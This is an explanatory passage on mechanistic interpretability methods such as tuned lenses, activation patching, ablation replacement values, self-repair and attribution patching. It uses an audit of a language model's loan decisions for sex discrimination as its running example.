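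But training also introduces an assumption, that the translator only converts what a layer has already worked out. It could also learn shortcuts. Suppose that in ordinary text a mention of discrimination usually leads to "Yes". The tuned lens might then show "Yes" at a layer where the model has read the word but hasn't yet compared the two applicants. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most influenced the lens and ablating them in the model. These directions tended to have a large influence on the model's output too. That is reassuring on average, but it doesn't show whether the lens is reliable on a particular loan prompt.

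A tuned lens can still work after the model is fine-tuned, which is useful for an auditor. Vicuna, for example, is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On conversations with Vicuna, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

### What changes in newer architectures

Most of these results come from GPT-2 and closely related models. Newer models keep the residual stream but change the steps around it, and each change affects what an auditor has to freeze.

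**RMSNorm** is the simplest case because it has no centring to fold. The vector $w$ is the gain multiplied by $u$, and the rest is the same as in the two-entry model.

**The position of the normalisation** matters more. Early transformers normalised the stream itself after each block, so every layer rescaled what all the earlier ones had written. Since GPT-2, most models have normalised only the copy of the stream that enters each block, without rescaling the stream itself. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) notes that almost all recent transformers had adopted this arrangement, which both lenses assume.

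Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, which appear in several of the fairness studies, normalise each block's input and also its output before adding it to the stream. The stream is still a sum, but a head no longer writes to it directly. If $a_1, \dots, a_H$ are the outputs of the heads in one layer, the layer adds

$$g_{\text{post}} \odot \frac{a_1+\dots+a_H}{s_{\text{post}}}$$

where $s_{\text{post}}$ is the root mean square of their sum and $g_{\text{post}}$ is a second gain. To give each head a share, the auditor has to freeze this scale as well as the final one. The shares still add up, but removing one head now changes the contribution of every other head in its layer before the final normalisation changes them again.

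The extra normalisation in Gemma models can also change the effect of a patch. Doubling an MLP layer's output before this step has almost no effect, because the division cancels it. The clinical researchers had to double an activation in OLMo to change patients' gender, and in a Gemma model they would have needed to apply that patch after the normalisation.

**Capped logits** break the final sum. Gemma 2 replaces each logit $z$ with

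$$30\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{z}{30}\right)$$

which keeps it between −30 and 30. Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 4 and "No" has 2. The cap hardly affects numbers this small, and the difference is 1.98. If a component then raises both by 20, the capped values are 19.9 and 18.8, and the difference is only 1.17. Without the cap, a component that raised both logits equally would have left the difference alone. The cap never changes which answer is ahead, so an auditor can divide the uncapped difference among the components as usual, but raising $e$ to the power of that difference no longer gives the odds between "Yes" and "No". Gemma 3 dropped the cap, so even two generations of one company's models need different calculations.

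## What does a patch measure? Contrast prompts, metrics and backup components

Activation patching needs less of this arithmetic, but a patching score compares two runs, so an auditor can use it to explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. Exactly what it explains depends on the second prompt, metric, replacement and direction the auditor chooses.

### Changing the income or changing the name

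In the loan prompt, a man and a woman have the same income, the woman has the better credit score, and she gets the smaller loan. An auditor could change the correct answer from "Yes" to "No" by halving the woman's income, which would give the lender an ordinary reason to lend her less. Replacing her with a second man, as Golgoon and colleagues did, also changes the correct answer to "No".

The two changes test for different things. Suppose one head carries information about the second applicant's sex to the end of the prompt. Halving her income leaves her sex the same, so the head writes nearly the same vector in both runs and gets a patching score of about zero. An auditor who tried only the income change could wrongly conclude that the head played no part in the answer.

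Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark. Neither finds components that respond only to the sentence being about a location, because all three versions are about a location.

Results can depend even on which word in the prompt is changed. In the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads when they changed only the second "John". When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, therefore used several contrasts, changing the word, the letter, or both in "The number of a's in apple is".

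A name swap also changes more than the applicant's sex:

- **Token count.** A common name may be one token and a rarer one two or three, so the two prompts may no longer line up.
- **Frequency and associations.** The model has seen some names far more often than others, and names also suggest age, ethnicity and class.
- **Pronouns.** Changing "She" to "He" adds a second difference between the prompts. Leaving it alone produces a man whom the text calls "She", which the model has rarely seen.
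- **The question.** With two men in the prompt, asking about gender discrimination becomes slightly odd, and the model might respond to the oddness.

A useful control is to swap the woman's name for another woman's. If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.9 after a woman-to-man swap and by 0.7 after a woman-to-woman swap, most of the effect probably comes from changing the name rather than the sex. The auditor should compare these raw changes rather than recovery percentages, which are divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. That gap should be tiny for a same-sex swap, so noise can produce a huge percentage.

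A patch can also remove the problem that the auditor wants to study. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for heads that settle a conflict between examples in a prompt. Patching clean activations into heads that only registered the conflict removed it, so those heads wrongly appeared to settle it. The researchers used logit attribution instead. The same problem could arise with an application that combines a high income with late payments, if the comparison application has no late payments.

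Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making narrow changes when searching for components, then confirming a finding on a wide range of prompts that vary every factor in the proposed explanation.

### Random noise or a real alternative

Zhang and Nanda published the first systematic comparison of these choices in 2023. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, as Meng and colleagues had done, and replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

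For factual recall, they used 145 prompt pairs and GPT-2 XL. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which agrees with the earlier finding that middle MLP layters matter most. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement words, across different numbers of restored layers.

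Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak, which was typically at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately.

The two methods also gave different results for attention heads. On 500 indirect object prompts, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also gave head 0.10 a negative score, although this head helps the model on ordinary prompts.

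They suspected that noise disrupts the model instead of just removing information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference after a word replacement, but only 49 per cent after noise.

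Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't say that results from noise are illusory. Replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. They recommend replacement wherever suitable words of equal length exist. This seems right for lending, because an auditor can describe an applicant with a different name or income, but not one represented by a random vector in place of "She".

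### Logit difference, probability or the decision

Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can miss a component that works against that answer. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowers the logit of the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name already had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed, because the cut-off for detecting a negative head was −0.027. The logit difference has no such lower bound, and Zhang and Nanda did detect the head when they used it.

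An auditor could run into the same problem with a refused loan. If the corrupted run gives "approve" a probability close to zero, a component that pushes towards refusal can barely lower it further.

Probability also exaggerates effects near an even split. If "Yes" and "No" are the only answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Yes" by 46 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only about 1.5. In the factual recall test with replacement words, the total effect of the last subject token was 4.33 times that of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

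The logit difference has a weakness too, because a patch that only damages the model can raise it. Suppose the difference is 2.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, where "Yes" has a logit of 1 and "No" a logit of 2. If a damaging patch lowers both logits to zero, the difference rises from −1.0 to 0, a recovery of 33 per cent, although the patch restored nothing about the applicant. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits.

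Researchers still often choose the logit difference. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses it, following Zhang and Nanda's recommendation. For questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four. According to the paper, a simple logit difference would highlight only components with large effects on the correct answer.

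A lender may care more about whether the decision changes. This is a poor metric for searching, because the result depends on how close the application was to the threshold. Suppose four heads each add 0.5 to the score for approval. If the total is 1.8, removing any one of them leaves the decision unchanged, but if the total is 0.3, removing any one reverses it, even though the heads do the same thing in both cases. The decision is a sensible metric for the confirmation test, once the search is over.

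### Zero, average or another applicant's value

Auditors who remove a component also have to choose what to put in its place. Suppose a head adds 2.5 to the logit difference on one application, 2.0 on an average application and 1.0 on the comparison application. If the scale and all later components stay the same, the results are:

| Replacement | Reduction in the logit difference | What it measures |
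|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | Everything the head contributes |
| Its average output | 0.5 | What is unusual about this application |
| Its output on the comparison application | 1.5 | What differs between the two applications |

The third method is noising, also called resample ablation, though some researchers use that term only when the replacement comes from a random prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes another method, which uses a fixed replacement chosen by training. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, training starts from the average and adjusts the replacement until removing the component harms the model as little as possible.

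*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar point for a simplified one-block model. If $\beta$ is the weight that the decision gives to a component, $\alpha$ is the component's level on the prompt under study and $\delta$ is the difference between its levels on the two prompts, then

$$\text{effect of patching} = \beta\,\delta, \qquad \text{effect of ablation} = -\beta\,\alpha$$

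Neither the patching effect nor the zero-ablation effect limits the other. In the example above, with a weight of 1, $\delta$ is −1.5 and $\alpha$ is 2.5. If the comparison application had given 3.0 instead, patching would have raised the score by 0.5, while zero ablation would still have lowered it by 2.5.

The choice of ablation can change what counts as the correct circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing the connection's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so under this method the circuit doesn't need it.

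They also retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, which kept 87 per cent of the logit difference in the original test. Reasonable changes to the method moved this figure above 100 per cent or below zero. It rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, and fell when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of averages.

The order of averaging also mattered. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the full model, a ratio of 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5 per cent. If an auditor reports only the final percentage, readers cannot tell which calculation produced it.

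Newer evidence suggests that the choice of replacement value can matter less when researchers remove many components at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. For circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops after zero ablation and after mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

More worryingly for an auditor, they also found that removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuit for a different task. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. If an ablation ruins a model's loan decisions, the auditor should therefore check whether it also ruins unrelated abilities, such as adding two numbers.

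### Two heads that can each do the job, and two that must work together

Suppose head A picks up the second applicant's sex from her name, and head B picks it up from "She". If either head is enough for the model to answer "Yes", they form an OR gate. Two heads form an AND gate if the model needs both to answer "Yes". For example, one might carry the applicant's sex and the other the information that the question is about gender.

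Heimersheim and Nanda use such gates to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. In the table, the logit difference is 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt changes the signals from both heads.

| Patch | Logit difference, OR gate | Logit difference, AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A only | 2 | −1 |
| Noise B only | 2 | −1 |
| Noise both | −1 | −1 |
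| Denoise A only | 2 | −1 |
| Denoise B only | 2 | −1 |
| Denoise both | 2 | 2 |

Noising one head of the OR gate has no effect because the other still supplies the clean signal, so an auditor who noised the heads one at a time would miss both. Denoising finds both, since restoring either head is enough to restore the answer. In the AND gate, noising either head breaks the answer, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted.

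*PatchLens* describes an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the relevant information was "encoded elsewhere". That interpretation would be wrong for both heads in an AND gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the results of noising and denoising, which would find both heads in either gate.

Even noising and denoising each head in turn can miss heads that matter. Suppose any two of three heads are enough for "Yes". Noising one leaves two working, so the answer stays the same. Denoising one restores only one of the two needed, so the answer doesn't change then either. The auditor would have to patch heads in pairs, and GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLP layers form 12,090 pairs, before counting token positions.

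A component can also get a high denoising score because of what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron.

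### When later components compensate

OR gates occur in real models when a backup component takes over from one that researchers have removed. Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in one task and suspected that dropout caused them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

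The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since later layers would also lose that layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

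In some examples, removing one attention layer caused a later one to add much more to the leading answer's logit. Late MLP layers, which normally reduced that logit, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Removing a layer that had added 1.0 would then lower the logit by only 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect predicted 92 per cent of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

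Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. For each head, they measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the model compensated so much that its prediction improved. An auditor therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

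Part of it comes from the final normalisation layer. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation scales up the other contributions. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the other contributions grow by 2 per cent when the head is removed. They rise from 14.5 to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, without any other head or MLP layer responding.

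Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on the tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation scale fell in 91 per cent of cases when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, in 99 per cent when they used the average, and in every case when they used zero. Across models, they estimate normalisation's contribution to self-repair at about 30 per cent, which they describe as a rough guide. Their summary presents this figure as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect, capping each token's value between 0 and 100 per cent.

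Both studies measured the logit of a single token, so the contribution from normalisation may be smaller when the metric is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, as with the errors in logit attribution.

Individual MLP neurons also compensated for removed heads. After the researchers removed one late head from Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Such neurons had often counteracted the head's output, and they did so less once the head was gone.

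### Whether a component "was not used"

A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component played no part in a decision, and McGrath and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same. If a head contributes a large share of the logit difference but removing it doesn't change the answer, the model may have used the head on this application without needing it. It would then be wrong to say either that the head "was not used" or that the model would have refused the loan without it.

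Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that even 30 per cent of an important component's effect is usually large enough to see. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation seldom hides the main ones. Borderline components are harder to classify, so a regulator might reasonably want tests that ablate them together with their likely backups.

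A lender can check whether its model used the applicant's sex by comparing the two unpatched runs. If changing only the applicant's sex moves the logit difference from 2.0 to 1.5, that information affected the score, even if patching each component separately had little effect. It reached the output by some route that patching one component at a time may have missed. If the two scores are equal, the lender has evidence about that application, but not about every other one.

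The lender could defend a narrower statement about a single component, such as "replacing this head's output, both alone and together with the outputs of these four other heads, changed the logit difference by less than 0.05 on these 200 applications in both patching directions".

### Activations the model never produces

Researchers have long worried that ablation puts a model into states that never occur in normal use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this as an argument against replacing activations with either zeros or averages. Using values from a real prompt reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If an auditor replaces the output of one head with its output for a male applicant, the other heads may still carry information that the applicant is a woman. The model may then be working with a combination of vectors that doesn't occur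 in normal use, even though each vector is normal by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching only part of a vector can easily produce an activation outside the normal range. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. They also tested three common methods on real models, and all three produced activations outside the normal range.

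Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the unusual part of the activation doesn't affect the model's next step, the patch still gives a valid result about the model's behaviour. The danger is that the patch might change the answer through a route the model never normally uses.

Grant and colleagues build a small network in which this happens. Each normal activation has four entries, and a positive final score means approval.

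| Activation | Entries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approval 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 |
| Normal approval 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Normal refusal 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Normal refusal 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Refusal 1 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

(The labels "approval" and "refusal" are for illustration; the original has only classes A and B.) The patch adds the difference between the average approval and the average refusal, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and this turns the refusal into an approval. But the whole score of 0.5 comes from one hidden unit, which adds the first two entries and subtracts the last two. That unit outputs zero for all four normal activations, so we learn nothing from the test about how the network normally approves anyone.

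One remedy is to move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of normal approvals. Here that is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero, so the apparent success disappears. But this point is also the average of the two normal approvals, and the network would refuse it. Averages can therefore be unnatural too, which is a reason for caution about mean ablation.

A patch can also seem harmless in one context but disrupt the output in another. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces approval on some inputs, but on others it produces a third, unrelated answer that the network would not normally give.

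Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem while training a map to find the part of an activation that holds a variable. They added a penalty for patched activations that are far from normal ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to normal ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, maps trained with the penalty also worked better on unfamiliar cases.

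They acknowledge that a hidden route may still be active when deviations are smaller, and they have no general way of telling harmful deviations from harmless ones. For now, they recommend reporting how far patched activations are from normal ones and repeating the test in other contexts. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, already includes a tool for spotting such deviations. The recommended use is alongside zero ablation.

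Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation scale, patching single connections instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the scale helps separate compensation by other components from rescaling, but an auditor may also need the result with the scale recomputed.

### What an audit report has to disclose

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, because the procedure partly determines what they find. For an audit of the loan prompt, the record might look like this (the results are invented):

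| Choice | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 loan comparisons, with a woman's name and pronoun changed to a man's; all names one token long; woman-to-woman swaps as a control |
| Component and position | Output of head 10.2 at the last position |
| Replacement | The head's output on the matching prompt, at its recorded size |
| Direction | Noising: 10 per cent loss. Denoising: 40 per cent recovery |
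| Metric | "Yes" minus "No", averaged before calculating percentages; both logits and all changed answers in an appendix |
| Variation | Middle half of the noising results: 2 to 19 per cent |
| Normalisation | Recomputed after each patch; results with a frozen scale in an appendix |
| Backup | Noising heads 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 together: 35 per cent loss |
| Unusual activations | 3 per cent of patched streams were further from the average than 99 per cent of normal ones |

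If the average logit difference was 2.0 on the clean prompts and −1.0 on the corrupted ones, a 10 per cent loss is a fall of 0.3. The auditor could then write that replacing head 10.2's output with its output on a matching prompt about two men reduced the preference for "Yes" by 0.3 on average.

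## Would a second auditor find the same components?

A second auditor who repeats this test on head 10.2 with the same prompts and settings should also measure a fall of 0.3. But if the bank hands over only the model and asks whether the model treats women differently, the new auditor has to write prompts, choose a search method and decide which components to report, and those might not include head 10.2.

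### Estimating patching effects from gradients

The two auditors may disagree because neither has time to test everything. An exact search takes 9,516 runs for one pair of loan prompts in GPT-2 Small, and testing single neurons in a large model takes far more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 runs a second, testing them all on one pair of prompts would take about ten months.

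Most searches therefore begin with attribution patching, which estimates the effects. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that a patch would make to it. A Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

where the gradient $\nabla M(a)$ is the slope at the recorded activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The software runs the model once on each prompt, then makes one backward pass, the calculation that also provides gradients during training. This gives the slope for every component at once, so three passes replace billions of runs.

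The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant throughout the swap. Take a unit whose output is $\tanh(a)$, a curve that flattens out near 1 and −1. Suppose the recorded value of $a$ is 3 and the patch would set it to 0. The slope at 3 is $1-\tanh^2(3)$, or about 0.01, so the estimated change is 0.01 × (−3), or −0.03. The true change is $\tanh(0)-\tanh(3)$, about −1.00. An auditor who relied on the estimate would discard a unit that matters a lot. For a patch from 0 to 3, the slope at the start is 1 and the estimate is 3, about three times the true change.

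The softmax in an attention head has similar flat regions. If a head puts nearly all its weight on "She", a tiny change to its query barely affects that weight, but replacing the whole query might shift the weight to the credit score.

Kramár and colleagues also describe failures caused by cancellation. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent but gets the direct effect right, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99, or 0.01, which is a tenth of the true value.

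### Better estimates

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, take the gradient at several points instead of one. Their method is called EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection between two components, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every component's output.
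2. Mix the embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, ending with the clean prompt alone.
3. Run the model on each mixture and compute the gradient at every component's input.
4. Average the $m$ gradients.
5. For each connection, multiply the change in the sender's output by the average gradient at the receiver's input.

For a connection from $u$ to $v$, the score is

$$\big(z'_u - z_u\big)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{v}M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

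where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on them. The researchers used five mixtures. In the tanh example, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and the estimate improves from −0.03 to −0.70.

On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching, and plain attribution patching always did worse. However, EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller. It was better mainly at identifying the few dozen most important connections.

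Software can then assemble a circuit automatically. Hanna and colleagues start from the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring connection that leads into a component already in the circuit. They ignore the sign of the score, so the circuit can also include components that work against the answer. On the task of matching verbs to subjects, circuits built from plain attribution patching didn't reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they had 1,000 connections. They lacked one crucial connection, from the embedding to the first MLP layer. On the indirect object task, circuits built from exact patching soon reproduced more than 80 per cent of the behaviour, while those from both fast methods levelled off at about 60 per cent.

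Hanna and colleagues also show why two auditors should compare the connections between components as well as lists of heads. They took the smallest attribution-patching circuit that included at least 90 per cent of the components in the published indirect object circuit. The attribution-patching circuit reproduced none of the behaviour, because the connections between its components were wrong or missing.

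Kramár and colleagues propose AtP\*, which handles flat regions and cancellation separately. To deal with flat regions, it recomputes the attention weights exactly for a patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that contributes −0.99 leaves the direct effect of 1.0.

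The researchers then run exact patches on the components with the largest estimates to remove false positives. To check for missed components, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect among them. In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. They measured how many runs the search took but not how far the estimated effects were from the exact ones.

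Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that correcting the non-linear step nearest to the component isn't enough, because most of attribution patching's error comes from how the rest of the network responds. In three families of models, they measured the curvature of the whole network at 2 to 66 times that of the neuron itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the second term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$, which takes one more backward pass. For large swaps, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and recompute both terms at each one.

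The tanh example shows why the number of steps matters:

| Method | Estimated change in the unit's output |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.03 |
| Gradients averaged over five points | −0.70 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.12 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.98 |
| Exact patching | −1.00 |

The gains were uneven in real models. Zhang and Wang measured the average error of their estimates for the five attention heads or other components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

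| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

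Only one of the 14 combinations of model and task in Zhang and Wang's main results showed the 72 to 90 per cent reduction in attention-head error that they attribute to the one-step correction. In Pythia-410M, the correction more than doubled the error because the swaps were too large for it. For factual recall, which they tested in five models, even five steps left errors of 32 to 64 per cent.

Their reliability score may be more useful to an auditor. It divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate:

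$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|}$$

For the tanh unit, $R$ is about 3, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that level flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and about two-thirds of those flags were false alarms. That is acceptable for a score used only to choose which components to check with exact runs.

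The choice of patching method can change which components an auditor reports. In GPT-2, head 4.11 ranks seventh on the indirect object task under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching, so an auditor who used attribution patching and reported the top 20 would leave it out. The corrected estimate moves it up to 12th. Even researchers who find the same component may describe it differently. Zhang and Wang call this head a duplicate-token head, while the original study of the circuit listed it as a previous-token head.

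### New samples and new settings

Some disagreement would remain even with exact measurements, because a component's effect also varies from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation for connections in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of an effect was often about half its average when measured exactly, and often larger than the average when estimated with attribution patching.

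A large sample makes the averages more precise, but small errors can still change which connections pass the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.100 and 0.095, with standard deviations half as large as those averages. After 100 prompts, each measured average will typically be off by about 0.005. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will have the higher measured average almost a quarter of the time, and an auditor who can include only one of the two will then pick the wrong one.

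To see how much whole circuits change, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and reran the entire EAP-IG search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The models were GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were identifying indirect objects, matching verbs to their subjects, and choosing a year later than a given one.

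They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits with ten connections each, seven of them in common, have an index of 7/13, or 0.54.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
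| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did, probably in part because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct prompts and so behaves like a smaller dataset. Circuits also varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small, which is a bad sign for the larger models that a bank might use.

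Different settings could produce almost entirely different circuits. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the method with a median circuit. The lowest overlap was 0.086 for the year task and 0.071 for indirect objects. The indirect object figure is weaker evidence, because poor circuits shouldn't be expected to overlap, and these had only 3 to 12 connections and gave different outputs from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. The year task is more worrying, since six of its seven circuits differed from the model on only about 20 per cent of prompts.

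The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average is well below that. They acknowledge that the overlap index treats every connection as equally important, so a few strong connections could be stable while the rest change from sample to sample.

### Many explanations for one small network

Two auditors could reach different explanations even with unlimited data and exact measurements. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

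The researchers removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to match each remaining neuron's behaviour to a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

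They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that behaved like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000.

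Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. This gives some hope that language models, which use the same components for many tasks, also have fewer explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in language models, but think anyone who claims this should demonstrate it.

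One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. Likewise, two auditors could describe a lending model differently and both predict correctly which applications it will refuse. Explanations at different levels of detail can also both be true. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, though they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification.

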